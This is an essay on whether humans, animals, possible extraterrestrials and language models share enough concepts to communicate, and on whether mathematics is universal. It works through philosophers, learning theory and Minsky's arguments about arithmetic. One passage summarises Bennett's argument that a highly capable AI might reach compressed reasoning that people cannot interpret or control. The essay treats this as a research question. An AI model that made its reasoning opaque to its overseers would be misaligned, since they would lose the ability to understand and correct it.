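# Common ground between human and machine minds, and mathematics as a shared language

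## What common ground is, and why mathematics is the candidate

Common ground is the knowledge, concepts and conventions that two parties share and can each assume the other has. Two neighbours have a great deal of it, a person and a dolphin have much less, and nobody knows how much a person would have with extraterrestrials. Philosophers, astronomers and computer scientists have all asked whether such different minds share enough to understand one another. Many of those who think they do expect the shared part to be mathematics. The question now also applies to AI systems, which can write fluent prose, prove theorems and answer within seconds.

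The term "common ground" comes from the study of language, where the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used it for what the people in a conversation take for granted together. Each person accepts it, believes that the others accept it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to machines. It defines common ground as background knowledge that the participants in an interaction share and presume, such as an understanding of the physical world, a vocabulary, or a way of representing information. The paper points out that without any common ground, every signal is meaningless, even between two parties who want the same thing and can exchange unlimited data. More complex messages need more common ground.

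Building common ground takes effort at first but makes later communication easier. Children spend years learning which words refer to which things, and after that they can talk with little effort. Scuba divers use only a few hand signs, each with one exact meaning, because they have little to tell one another under water and a mistake could kill them. Users of American Sign Language learn a full language, ambiguity included, because they want to be able to talk about anything. Strangers who cannot meet have no chance to learn a language together, so they have to start from something they already share.

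Each side also has to be able to count on the common ground. In April 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two Sun-like stars and listened at 1420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen emits. Vakoch (2014) recounts in *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* that Drake hoped astronomers on other worlds would also know this frequency and treat it as a meeting place. Hydrogen behaves the same way everywhere, but the plan also required someone at the other end to know the frequency and expect a listener to choose it.

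*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) proposes a less demanding standard, under which two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs, for instance if they predict the same next numbers after seeing the start of a sequence. Anyone can test this, but two minds can match on every case so far and still generalise differently, meaning that they apply what they learned from those cases to new ones in different ways. Suppose that two systems see 1, 2, 4, 8 and both predict 16. One doubles the previous number. The other counts the largest number of regions that a circle can be divided into by straight lines joining points on its edge, starting with one point and adding one each time. For the next term, the first system predicts 32 and the second predicts 31.

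### Four claims about a shared truth

Someone who calls mathematics universal may have any of four claims in mind. Take the statement that 1679 equals 23 times 73.

- The statement is true everywhere.
- Both parties know it.
- Both parties form it with the same concepts.
- Each party can recognise the other's signs for it.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that mathematical truths hold everywhere. Whyte remarks in *Mathematical SETIbacks* that the Pythagorean theorem would not become false in another solar system. De Bruin (2001), in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, agrees that no experiment could falsify a mathematical statement, but adds that some part of the cosmos may differ so much from ours that our mathematics would never arise there. Philosophers do disagree about what makes mathematical statements true. The mathematician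 Carl DeVito contrasts strict formalists with extreme Platonists, who hold that numbers exist independently of anybody's mind and that mathematicians discover them much as an explorer finds an island. DeVito observes that, on the Platonist view, extraterrestrials could discover the same objects, though the existence of those objects does not guarantee that they would.

So knowledge needs an argument of its own, which popular accounts tend to skip. In the film *Contact*, a radio signal from space consists of the first hundred prime numbers, the numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves. The online mathematics magazine Plus explains that the indivisibility of primes is a universal truth, which humans know and any creatures of comparable intelligence should therefore know too. It gives no argument for that "should". Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gives the reason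 that all problem-solvers work under the same limits of space, time and materials.

Two parties who both know a truth may still understand it through different concepts. One may think of 23 times 73 as adding up 73 copies of 23, and the other as the area of a rectangle. Both get 1679, so the difference stays hidden until somebody tries to extend multiplication to new cases. Repeated addition gives no obvious sense to the square root of 2 times the square root of 3, and area gives none to a product of four lengths. De Bruin's argument, as Whyte reports it, depends on this difference. It holds that human history and biology led people to the mathematical concepts they have, and that another history could have led to others without making any theorem false.

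A reader can misunderstand signs even when truth, knowledge and concepts pose no problem. The ancient Maya wrote numbers in base twenty, with a dot for one, a bar for five and a mark for zero. In a plain count, 1679 is written from top to bottom as four dots, then three dots, then three bars with four dots: 4 × 400, plus 3 × 20, plus 19. In Maya calendar counts, however, the third place from the bottom stood for 360 days instead of 400, so the same marks would mean 1519. A reader who took that place to mean 400 could get the date wrong by 160 days without making any mistake in arithmetic.

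The anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley, writing in Vakoch's volume, take the Maya case further because the cultural gap is about as wide as any between two human civilisations. In the 1860s the Abbé Brasseur de Bourbourg worked out the basics of the numerals and the calendar, using a sixteenth-century Spanish bishop's record of the signs for days and months beside their names. Scholars then worked out Maya mathematics and the cycles of the Sun, the Moon and Venus, but they could not read the rest of the writing. Nearly ninety years passed before the Russian epigrapher Yuri Knorozov showed, in 1952, that the signs recorded a spoken language and that the surviving Mayan languages could help scholars to read them. Finney and Bentley think the early success with numbers did harm by encouraging the belief that every sign stood directly for an idea. Because of that belief,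 scholars mistook a carved altar at Copan, which shows sixteen rulers of the city, for the record of an astronomy congress.

The Maya case is good evidence that shared arithmetic does not by itself lead to understanding everything else. It is weaker evidence about interstellar messages, because Maya scribes were not trying to teach strangers to read, and a sender who was might do better. Finney and Bentley present the story as a warning, not as proof that such communication is impossible. Still, Knorozov's successors could consult living speakers of related languages, which nobody could do for a signal from another star.

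### Three kinds of partner

How much this matters depends on who the partner is. The table lists what three kinds of partner have in common with people.

| | Another animal species | An extraterrestrial civilisation | An AI system trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Earth, though perhaps the sea | The same physics and chemistry, on an unknown world | Computers on Earth; the rest of the world at second hand |
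| Body | Close to ours in apes, remote in an octopus | Unknown | None, or in some cases a robot |
| Evolutionary history | Common up to a branching point | None in common, unless life has spread between planets | None of its own; people built it |
| Training data | Its own experience, with little or no human language | Nothing from Earth, as far as anyone knows | Human writing in enormous amounts |
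| Chance to reply | At once, but without a common language | After years at best, perhaps after millennia | Within seconds, in a human language |

Common ground has been hard to find even with animals, which seem like the easy case. Michael Arbib, in an essay on the website of the Big Ear radio observatory, observes that language works well between people because it draws on experience they already share. The phrase "you know" relies on that experience, so it would be no help to an intelligence that evolved along other lines. If whales and dolphins have a language, he suggests, life in the sea must shape it, and an idea that is obvious to them may be complicated for us. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Whyte takes his point to be about behaviour: people learn what a stranger's words mean by seeing how the words go with what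 the stranger does. She resists reading the remark as a point about evolutionary distance, which would suggest that an extraterrestrial would be far harder to understand than a lion, a fellow mammal that shares most of our evolutionary history. People could at least try to learn a lion's words by watching it, but they could not do this with a fixed message from another star, because they could not see its senders.

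Any extraterrestrials who can receive a radio message have built a radio receiver, so the senders can assume that their recipients know some physics and engineering.

An AI system is a stranger mixture, and seeing why takes some background. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values called weights, combines the results and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, an automatic procedure compares the network's output with the desired output for each example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The lists of numbers inside the network are its representations, which stand for inputs or concepts. A large language model is a very large neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of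 writing, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind.

Such a model has no childhood, no hunger and usually no body, but it has processed more human writing than any person could read. Dafoe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that common ground between humans and machines was perhaps the greatest challenge of all, and they described building a useful chatbot as the linguistic form of that challenge. Developers have since built useful chatbots, which is considerable progress by Yampolskiy's standard of matching outputs. But the doubler and the region-counter also produced matching outputs for five terms before their answers diverged.

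When two parties reach the same idea independently, their agreement is some evidence that minds in general tend to reach it. A language model's agreement with people about arithmetic is not independent, because the model's training text is full of human arithmetic. Machines that start without human text would be a cleaner test, but their record in language is discouraging. Dafoe and colleagues describe experiments in which artificial agents develop their own signals while working together on a task. Unlike human languages, the resulting codes typically do not build complex meanings out of reusable parts, and their signs do not follow the pattern in which a few words are very common and most are rare. AI systems do have one great advantage as objects of study, which is that researchers can read every number in a network while it works. Nobody can do this with a dolphin or an extraterrestrial.

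### The case for mathematics

In September 1971 the American and Soviet academies of sciences sponsored a conference on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence at the Byurakan observatory in Soviet Armenia. The historian Steven Dick, in Vakoch's volume, lists Francis Crick, Freeman Dyson, Marvin Minsky, two anthropologists and the historian William McNeill among those present. McNeill doubted that people could understand a signal from another civilisation if they received one. Finney and Bentley place him among the critics of the idea that all intelligent species, or all those with radio, think in fundamentally the same way.

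Crick's reply began, "I think you do not allow for the existence of mathematics" (Sagan, *Communication with extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI)*, 1973, quoted in Whyte). He called mathematics a natural language, said one could easily argue that both parties would have it in common, and added that it is easy to put into a notation suitable for transmission. McNeill remained unconvinced. According to Whyte, most of the others sided with Crick, but the participants were mainly natural scientists, so their preference is weak evidence that he was right.

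The reply is very compressed compared with the four claims. Calling mathematics a language common to both parties asserts both that they know the same truths and that they have the same concepts. The remark about notation concerns how easily the sender can write, and leaves open whether the receiver can read. But Crick had good reasons to turn to mathematics first. A greeting depends on custom and a melody on ears, whereas a number can arrive as a count of pulses in any medium the receiver can detect. Arithmetic also lets a reader check a statement without trusting the sender. In an example that Plus gives from *Contact*, the sender uses only sums to teach the words "true" and "false". The signs for "2 + 3 = 5" come with one extra sign, and those for "2 + 3 = 4" with a different one. A reader who has worked out the numerals can see that the first sum is right and the second wrong, and can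 guess what the extra signs mean.

After the conference, the same reasoning lay behind the message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent in 1974. Its 1679 binary characters form a picture only if the recipient arranges them in a rectangle whose sides are the factors 23 and 73. Whyte quotes a much more recent report from the Keck Institute for Space Studies, according to which the only unbiased assumption searchers can make is that mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory are universal. There is a similar hope for AI systems, because a computer program can check every step of a formal proof, whoever or whatever wrote it.

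This hope raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the animals, civilisations and machines that people might actually deal with are likely to have concepts close enough to ours to work with. Observation and experiment can help answer this, and a few exceptions would matter little. The second is whether shared ground is guaranteed for every possible mind, or at least for every mind of some stated kind. A single exception would refute such a guarantee, and only a proof could establish it, however many favourable examples we found.

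Yampolskiy shows how hard it would be to guarantee that all minds share concepts. He treats every mind as a program and concludes that there are infinitely many, with all human minds in one tiny region of the space. He also argues that some minds have so many more possible states than a human brain that no human could ever fully understand them. But conversation does not require full understanding, and people talk to each other every day without it. The minds people might meet are also a selected group rather than a random draw from all possible programs. Evolution shaped the animals, any extraterrestrials people could contact by signal have had to master radio, and language models learned from human writing. These constraints can make shared concepts much more likely, but they do not guarantee any.

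## The view that a mind generalises only within its own senses and concepts

On the most pessimistic view in this debate, a mind learns from what it senses, sorts it in ways that depend on its body and its past, and generalises from there to new cases. A mind with different senses and a different past would generalise differently, and on this view the two might have almost nothing to say to each other.

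The astronomer S. G. Djorgovski (2025) gives a recent version of this view in *Imagining the Alien*, arguing that people imagine aliens by rearranging life on Earth. When the newspaper *The Sun* invented a lunar civilisation in 1835, it described the inhabitants as humans with fur and bat-like wings. Djorgovski suspects that built-in limits of the human mind cause this failure to imagine anything stranger. His evidence for such limits is weak. Newspapers write to please human readers, and he names several novelists, including Stanisław Lem, who imagined aliens unlike anything on Earth. Biologists and philosophers have made the case more carefully.

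### Perceived worlds and closed truths

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that every animal lives in its own environment, made up of what it can perceive and do. His best-known example is the female tick, which has no eyes. She climbs a twig and waits until she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off. Then she lets go, and if she lands on something warm, she searches for bare skin and burrows in. Hardly anything else in the wood exists for her. Uexküll adds that the wider surroundings in which a human observer sees the tick are themselves only the observer's own environment.

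He did not think that animals share a single space, because even one person lives in several. If an experimenter touches someone's nape with the two points of a compass, a little over a centimetre apart, the person feels two points. As the compass moves down the back without being closed, the points seem to draw together until they feel like one. When someone lifts a cup to their mouth, it grows in the space of sight but stays the same size in the space of touch.

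These observations show that perception picks out only part of the world, and that the part differs between bodies. They do not show that a mind can never learn about the rest. The compass experiment works only because the experimenter knows that the distance between the points has not changed. Uexküll also reconstructed the tick's world without being a tick, though a tick could not reconstruct ours. He gave other researchers the same task of finding the signals that an animal responds to and building up its environment from them.

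The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, asked what such a reconstruction leaves out. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, and a scientist can learn how the sonar works. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought people could not imagine the bat's experience, because human imagination draws on human experience. Martians would have the same trouble imagining ours, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, because humans know what it is like.

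Nagel took this to show that some facts are beyond the reach of human concepts. One reason may be that people have not found the right concepts yet. He pointed out that transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had wiped out humanity before Georg Cantor discovered them. But he also thought there could be facts that people would never grasp, however long the species lasted, because the structure of the human mind does not allow the concepts needed.

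In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel also says that members of very different species could both understand the same physical events, which counts against using the bat to deny all understanding between species. His example is a Martian scientist with no sense of sight, who could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon, but never the human concept of lightning, which is connected to how a flash looks. If Nagel is right, physics is easier to share across species than experience is. Arithmetic looks at least as easy to share as the physics of lightning, since any sense can be used to count.

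Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn made a broader claim, about truths of any kind. Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if a mind's inborn structure limits the concepts it can form, there are thoughts it cannot think, and he saw no reason to exempt humans. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead it to understand that property. Monkeys may be able to understand properties closed to rats, and people properties closed to monkeys. McGinn proposed that the property of the brain that produces consciousness is closed to people. People have access to consciousness only through introspection and to the brain only through the senses, and he argued that no concept developed from either source could connect the two.

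The comparison with rats and monkeys makes it plausible that human understanding has limits too, but it is only an analogy. Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys cannot even understand the questions they fail to answer, whereas people have discussed the problem of consciousness for centuries. A mind can also be closed to one property without being closed to others. Even if humans can never understand consciousness and some other species can never understand music, the two could still discuss chemistry.

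### Why every learner needs a bias

Learning theory has a more exact version of the worry, which applies to any learner, conscious or not. Suppose three switches control a lamp. Each switch is down (0) or up (1), so there are eight possible settings. A learner has seen the lamp stay off at 000, 001, 010 and 100, and come on at 011. Several simple rules fit all five observations but give different predictions for the other three settings.

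| Unseen setting | On if at least two switches are up | On if the second and third switches are up | On if exactly two switches are up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | on | off | on |
| 110 | on | off | on |
| 111 | on | on | off |

The observations give no reason to prefer any of these rules. The lamp could be on or off at each of the three unseen settings, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible behaviours fit everything the learner has seen. At any one of these settings, the lamp is on in four of the eight behaviours and off in the other four, so either guess is right in four. Any set of three guesses therefore gets 12 out of 24 right across all eight behaviours. On average, a learner who follows the most sensible-looking rule does no better than one who always predicts the opposite.

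David Wolpert proved the general result, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Its simplest form covers yes-or-no functions on a finite set of inputs. For any learner and any error-free observations, if all the functions that fit the observations count equally, the learner's average error rate on the inputs it has not seen is exactly one half.

A learner can therefore do better than chance only if it prefers some completions to others before it has any evidence that separates them. This preference, called its inductive bias, may be for short rules, or it may come from the layout of a neural network or from senses that register some differences and miss others. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the extreme case of a learner with an empty hypothesis, which can only write out its data in full and generalises nothing.

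It is easy to read too much into the theorem, because its average includes an enormous number of functions without any pattern. Three switches have 8 settings and therefore allow 256 functions. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings and allow 2 to the power of 1,048,576 functions, almost none of which can be described much more briefly than by listing every outcome. As Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016) explain in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox*, there are far fewer short strings than long ones, so only a tiny fraction of the functions can have short descriptions.

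Real learners all live in one universe with plenty of patterns, so they do not face that average. Each needs a bias that suits the part of the universe it deals with. The theorem leaves open whether two successful learners have different biases. A common world might well favour similar ones, at least in learners that, unlike a tick and an astronomer, face similar problems.

### How far two standards of simplicity can differ

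One bias that all good learners may share is a preference for simple explanations. Mathematicians measure the simplicity of a string of bits exactly by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

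The length of the program depends on the machine that runs it, so two minds that work like different machines could disagree about what is simple. The invariance theorem limits their disagreement. Call a machine universal if it can run any program, once someone supplies a suitable encoding. Let K_U(x) be the complexity of a string x on one universal machine U, and K_V(x) its complexity on another, V. Then there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

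|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To see why, take the shortest program that prints x on V. It also works on U if a programmer puts an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus that length. The same reasoning holds with the machines swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Because c is fixed, it hardly matters for very long strings.

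The constant c may matter a great deal for short records, because the theorem does not limit its size for a given pair of machines. A machine could print one particular record of a million coin tosses when it receives the single bit 1, and run every program that begins with 0 in the ordinary way. That record would have a complexity of one bit on this machine and about a million bits on an ordinary one. The lamp's behaviour fills only eight bits, so even with a constant of a few dozen bits, two machines could rank the 256 possible lamps in opposite orders.

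The effect on learning can be large but need not be permanent. One kind of ideal learner halves its initial confidence in a hypothesis for every extra bit in the program that expresses it. If that program is 100 bits longer on one learner's machine than on another's, their initial confidence can differ by a factor of about 10^30. About 100 yes-or-no observations would cancel the difference, if the hypothesis predicts them correctly and its rivals predict them no better than chance. Although a learner with three switches will never get that many, an astronomer might collect them in an evening.

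The constant can also be small. Yampolskiy mentions a universal machine with four internal states and six symbols, whose 22 instructions can be written out in fewer than 200 bits. Nobody knows how large the constant would be between a human and an extraterrestrial, or whether either would be close enough to an ideal learner for the question to make sense.

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) that simplicity depends entirely on the interpreter. He cites Jan Leike's result that AIXI, an idealised agent that favours short programs, is the best possible one only if its judges score it on the same reference machine that it uses to measure program length. Bennett also proves that in a language with a separate word for every possible fact, every rule is one word long. For example, a language with 256 words, one for each possible lamp, would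 make all the lamps equally simple.

Real organisms have limited vocabularies, by which Bennett means everything their bodies and brains allow them to register or do. He argues that natural selection favours vocabularies in which the most widely useful rules take the shortest forms, and that this is why simple rules tend to work. If he is right, a mind's sense of simplicity reflects the tasks that shaped it. Minds with similar tasks would therefore have a reason to agree about what is simple, even though minds with different tasks would differ.

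### Bennett's argument from alien signals to capable machines

In 2021 Bennett used related ideas to address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found extraterrestrial life even though it seems likely to exist. He supposed that an intelligence in our part of space emits radio signals and neither hides nor tries to reach us, and asked why people might fail to notice or understand it.

1. People use language to convey intent, meaning the goals behind what they say and do. No cluster of sensations corresponds to a word like "politics" or "ex-wife".
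2. A listener infers a speaker's intent by constructing a rationale for the speaker's behaviour. In effect, the listener asks what goal would have led it to act in the same way.
3. This works only if the two have had similar experiences and have similar compulsions, such as hunger and pain, so that the same things matter to both.
4. To a creature with other compulsions, a signal may mean something else or nothing at all. The creature may not even notice it, since attention filters out whatever does not matter.
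5. An advanced intelligence would probably compress its signals to save on transmission and storage. Ideal compression removes every usable pattern, so the result looks like random noise to anyone without the decoder.
6. Generalising well is closely related to compressing well, so a very capable AI would probably arrive at highly compressed solutions. People might then be unable to interpret its reasons, just as they could not interpret the signal.

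Bennett concluded that the more intelligent party has to do the work of making itself understood. He thought an AI with human-like sensors, compulsions and surroundings might be similar enough to us to communicate with us. But to guarantee that they could interpret and control it, people might have to restrict how it forms solutions, which would impair it.

The third and fourth steps of the argument concern missing concepts, and the last two concern a separate obstacle, a missing decoder. A compressed cookery book looks like noise until someone unpacks it, though it contains ordinary recipes. Someone could know every concept in a message but be unable to decode it, or could decode it and still understand nothing.

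*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) states the part about concepts mathematically. In its model, an organism consists of a vocabulary, a set of experiences, the symbols it can form from them, its feelings about those symbols and its preferences among them. For two organisms to grasp each other's meaning, they must be able to affect each other, have similar feelings, experiences and preferences, and be reasonably good at inference. If one organism's vocabulary contains nothing similar to the other's, it cannot represent the other's intent at all.

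This conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Bennett counts two symbols as roughly equivalent only if the associated feelings, experiences and preferences are similar. By that standard, a child who dreads arithmetic and a mathematician who loves it might not mean the same thing by 2 + 3 = 5, even if they agree on every sum. This test is much stricter than Yampolskiy's, which requires only matching outputs, and it suits threats and promises better than numbers. Bennett also concludes that language models mean nothing by what they say, because no feelings drive them. As further evidence, he argues that they imitated arithmetic without understanding it and notes that Bing Chat once mistook one person with several hobbies for several people. These examples date from 2023 or earlier and are weak evidence about later systems.

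The part about noise depends on perfect compression, which Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan explain is unattainable. No program can reliably certify that a long string has no shorter description. If one could, it could search for the first million-bit string with that property and print it. The search program would then be a short description of a string that supposedly has none. Practical methods leave some order in the compressed message. Lempel-Ziv-Welch, a common method, cuts a message into the shortest pieces that have not yet occurred and replaces most of each piece with a pointer to an earlier part of the message.

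Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan propose statistical tests for such traces. They tried one test on artificial mixtures of random and regular sequences, and its results varied with the proportions of the mixture. They did not try it on compressed messages, so their work does not show how well it would detect one. Even if the test detected a message, someone would still have to work out what it meant.

Bennett's later paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), weakens the sixth step. It compares choosing the shortest hypothesis that fits the data with choosing the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least. "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything. Bennett proves, assuming all tasks are equally likely, that choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of generalising and that choosing the shortest is neither necessary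 nor sufficient for that.

Bennett also compared choosing the weakest hypothesis with choosing the shortest on binary addition and multiplication, with 16 possible cases each. After seeing 14 cases of addition, the program recovered the complete set in 68 per cent of trials with the weakest hypothesis and 24 per cent with the shortest. After six cases, the figures were 11 and 10 per cent, which is no clear difference. These are toy problems, and the proof depends on Bennett's formal definition of a task. The proof does not overturn the no-free-lunch theorem. Every complete rule for the lamp allows eight combinations of setting and outcome, so if weakness means the number of combinations allowed, no rule is weaker than another.

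If an AI can generalise well without compressing, its reasons need not look like noise. In a 2024 paper, Bennett partly restores the link between generalisation and compression, since he expects widely useful rules to take short forms in a limited vocabulary. But a short form is hard to read only for someone who does not know the vocabulary, and researchers can look for an AI system's vocabulary inside the system.

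### Whether different biases can cut minds off from each other

Every learner needs a bias, but the pessimistic view holds only if biases differ so much that no amount of evidence or conversation could bring two minds to a shared understanding. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have good grounds for believing that such a case exists. He built on Willard Van Orman Quine's thought experiment about a linguist who has to translate an unknown language. The linguist knows neither what the speakers believe nor what their words mean, and can work out one only by making assumptions about the other. So the linguist has to assume that most of what the speakers say about their surroundings is true, and match their sentences to those surroundings.

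Davidson argued that if a linguist's attempt at translation fails completely, the linguist has no reason to think that the noises are a language at all. If it mostly succeeds, the linguist may discover real differences in concepts, but can describe them only because the two sides agree about so much else. Either way, the linguist never finds something that is clearly a language but wholly untranslatable.

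Nagel answered this argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could use Davidson's reasoning to deny that anyone has thoughts they cannot translate, and they would be wrong, because other people understand general relativity. A mind may exist even if we fail to recognise it, and Bennett describes such a case, in which an organism affects people who do not realise it is there. Davidson's argument still supports the conclusion that people already have a lot in common with anyone they can recognise as a speaker, but it does not establish that they would recognise every speaker.

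Instruments let people study things they cannot sense, which answers the part of the pessimistic view that concerns the senses. Uexküll himself called telescopes, microphones and radio sets "perception tools". People cannot feel radio waves, yet they have used them to study the sky since the 1930s. A defender of the view can reply that an instrument only turns a signal into something a person can see or hear, and that the person still has to interpret it with human concepts.

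The early history of radio gives this reply some support. According to Djorgovski, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed they had detected signals from Mars, and Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. They were listening at a few kilohertz, and waves of that frequency cannot pass through the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that none of them knew about. The astronomer Percival Lowell drew detailed maps of canals on Mars, which turned out to be an optical illusion. But people did find these mistakes, in Lowell's case with the help of the Mariner space probes of the 1960s. New data can correct a bias as well as reinforce it, provided somebody can think of the right explanation. Although Djorgovski has doubts about human imagination, he allows, much as the Keck Institute report does, that mathematics and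 the basic sciences may be universal.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can always find the right explanation eventually. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can imitate any other computing machine when given its description. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar way. With enough time, and with paper or computers to extend their memory, they could understand anything that any other being can. A more advanced mind might be faster or have more memory, but in his view it could have no thoughts that we could not in principle understand.

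Turing's result shows that a person with a pencil could carry out any program, including one that reproduced an alien's reasoning, but the person could do so without understanding it. The machine with 22 instructions could also run the program, and nobody would credit that machine with insight. Deutsch accepts that understanding also requires the ability to invent and criticise explanations. Turing's proof does not cover this ability, so the claim that the ability is universal needs separate support.

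Time also matters, since a person working by hand at one step per second would need more than 30,000 years to complete a trillion operations. Yampolskiy observes that a mind with unlimited computing power could solve any problem by trying every possibility, but real minds must use shortcuts, which bias where they look first. Two universal learners may therefore try different hypotheses, even though each can express all of the other's. By the invariance theorem, expressing a hypothesis in the other learner's terms takes at most c extra bits. Whether either learner would reach it in practice depends on how large c is, how much evidence they both have, and how long they can keep searching.

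## The view that all problem-solvers arrive at arithmetic

Two minds with different biases could still reach the same idea if it were so easy to find that any long search would come across it. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in 1985 that arithmetic is such an idea. He expected that people and extraterrestrials could converse if both wanted to, because they would think in similar ways. He admitted that his arguments for this were very weak.

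### Limited minds and their symbols

The first argument, which Minsky calls economics, starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, can take 2 to the power of 50 forms, about a quadrillion, so an animal that remembered only whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. It does much better if it groups features that tend to stay together into objects, because it may then meet a familiar object in a new scene. It also needs to notice causes, the features that help it predict what an action will do, and to keep track of goals so that it can decide how to use its time. Minsky concludes that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and for the procedures that achieve those goals.

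Minsky considers the objection that aliens might take in whole scenes at once, without dividing them into things. He replies that this would be too inefficient. A memory that works like a hologram makes it easy to tell whether one picture contains a copy of another, but very hard to tell how two parts of a picture relate to each other. This makes it likely that any capable mind divides up the world somehow, but other minds might divide it in different places, as Uexküll's tick does with its few signals of smell and warmth. Minsky therefore needs a second argument to show that at least some ideas are the same for everyone.

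### A search through very small machines

His second argument, the sparseness principle, is that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two will usually be identical. A short list of rules can have endless consequences, but only a few short lists exist, so there is rarely another one whose consequences are only slightly different.

Minsky based the principle partly on an experiment with Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a list of rules. For each internal state and each symbol on the tape, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out possible lists of rules one by one and looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything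 interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one.

Minsky called these counting machines A-machines. He argued that a B-machine, which counts in a similar but not identical way, would have to be much more complicated, so a brain would probably find many A-machines before it found a B-machine.

A few thousand machines is a small sample. With two symbols and a head that moves one square left or right at each step, there are 64 possible machines with one state, 20,736 with two and more than 16 million with three. But the argument concerns only what a search finds first, so the sample size matters less than the choice of formalism. A Turing machine has a tape and a head that writes on it, and adding another mark is about the simplest thing it can keep doing forever. The invariance theorem does little to resolve this problem, because its constant can easily be larger than the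 differences in length between programs of only a few rules.

Cellular automata, which Stephen Wolfram began to study in the early 1980s, provide a partial check. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. If the row starts with one black cell, some rules wipe it out. One rule turns it into a black block that gains two cells at every step, which is counting of a sort. Another produces triangles nested within triangles, and a third produces a pattern that looks random. Counting appears early in this formalism too, but so do other interesting behaviours.

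Minsky also cites AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that rediscovered many principles of arithmetic. Lenat started AM with about a hundred concepts and a couple of hundred rules of thumb for choosing what to explore, so his choices partly determined how it reached arithmetic.

### The rigidity of arithmetic

Minsky's other evidence is that nobody can change arithmetic just a little. Suppose someone insists that 139 and 145 are the same number. Subtracting 139 from both makes 0 and 6 the same. Since 4 + 5 equals 6 + 3, it must then also equal 0 + 3, so the sum of 4 and 5 is smaller than either of them. Leaving out the number 4 also causes problems. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Someone who fixed every such problem would end up with ordinary arithmetic again, with some of the numbers renamed.

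As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. A short proof shows why he failed. Suppose every number except zero consists of a size and one of three signs, and multiplying by the second sign three times leads back to the first. Then −1 must also have a size and one of these signs, and its square must be 1. But in this system only 1 has the square 1, so −1 equals 1, and 1 + 1 equals 0.

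The mathematician Richard Dedekind had already given the rigidity of the counting numbers an exact form in 1888. He considered any system that has a first number and a way of stepping to the next, and that meets three conditions:

- No number comes before the first.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- Stepping on from the first number eventually reaches every other.

Dedekind proved that any two such systems differ only in the names of their numbers. This supports Minsky, but only for minds that accept all three conditions. Without the first condition, 6 can equal 0, as on a clock with six hours. Without the second, counting can go "one, two, three, many", and the number after "many" is "many" again.

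Both of these systems are simple, so Minsky goes too far when he says that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". He says that clock-like systems are useless for keeping track of real things. That is true for counting sheep but not for days of the week, since ten days after a Monday is always a Thursday. He also grants that whether two ideas count as similar depends on how someone wants to use them. His argument is strongest for minds that need exact counts with no upper limit, and whether a mind needs them depends on how it lives.

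### Beyond counting

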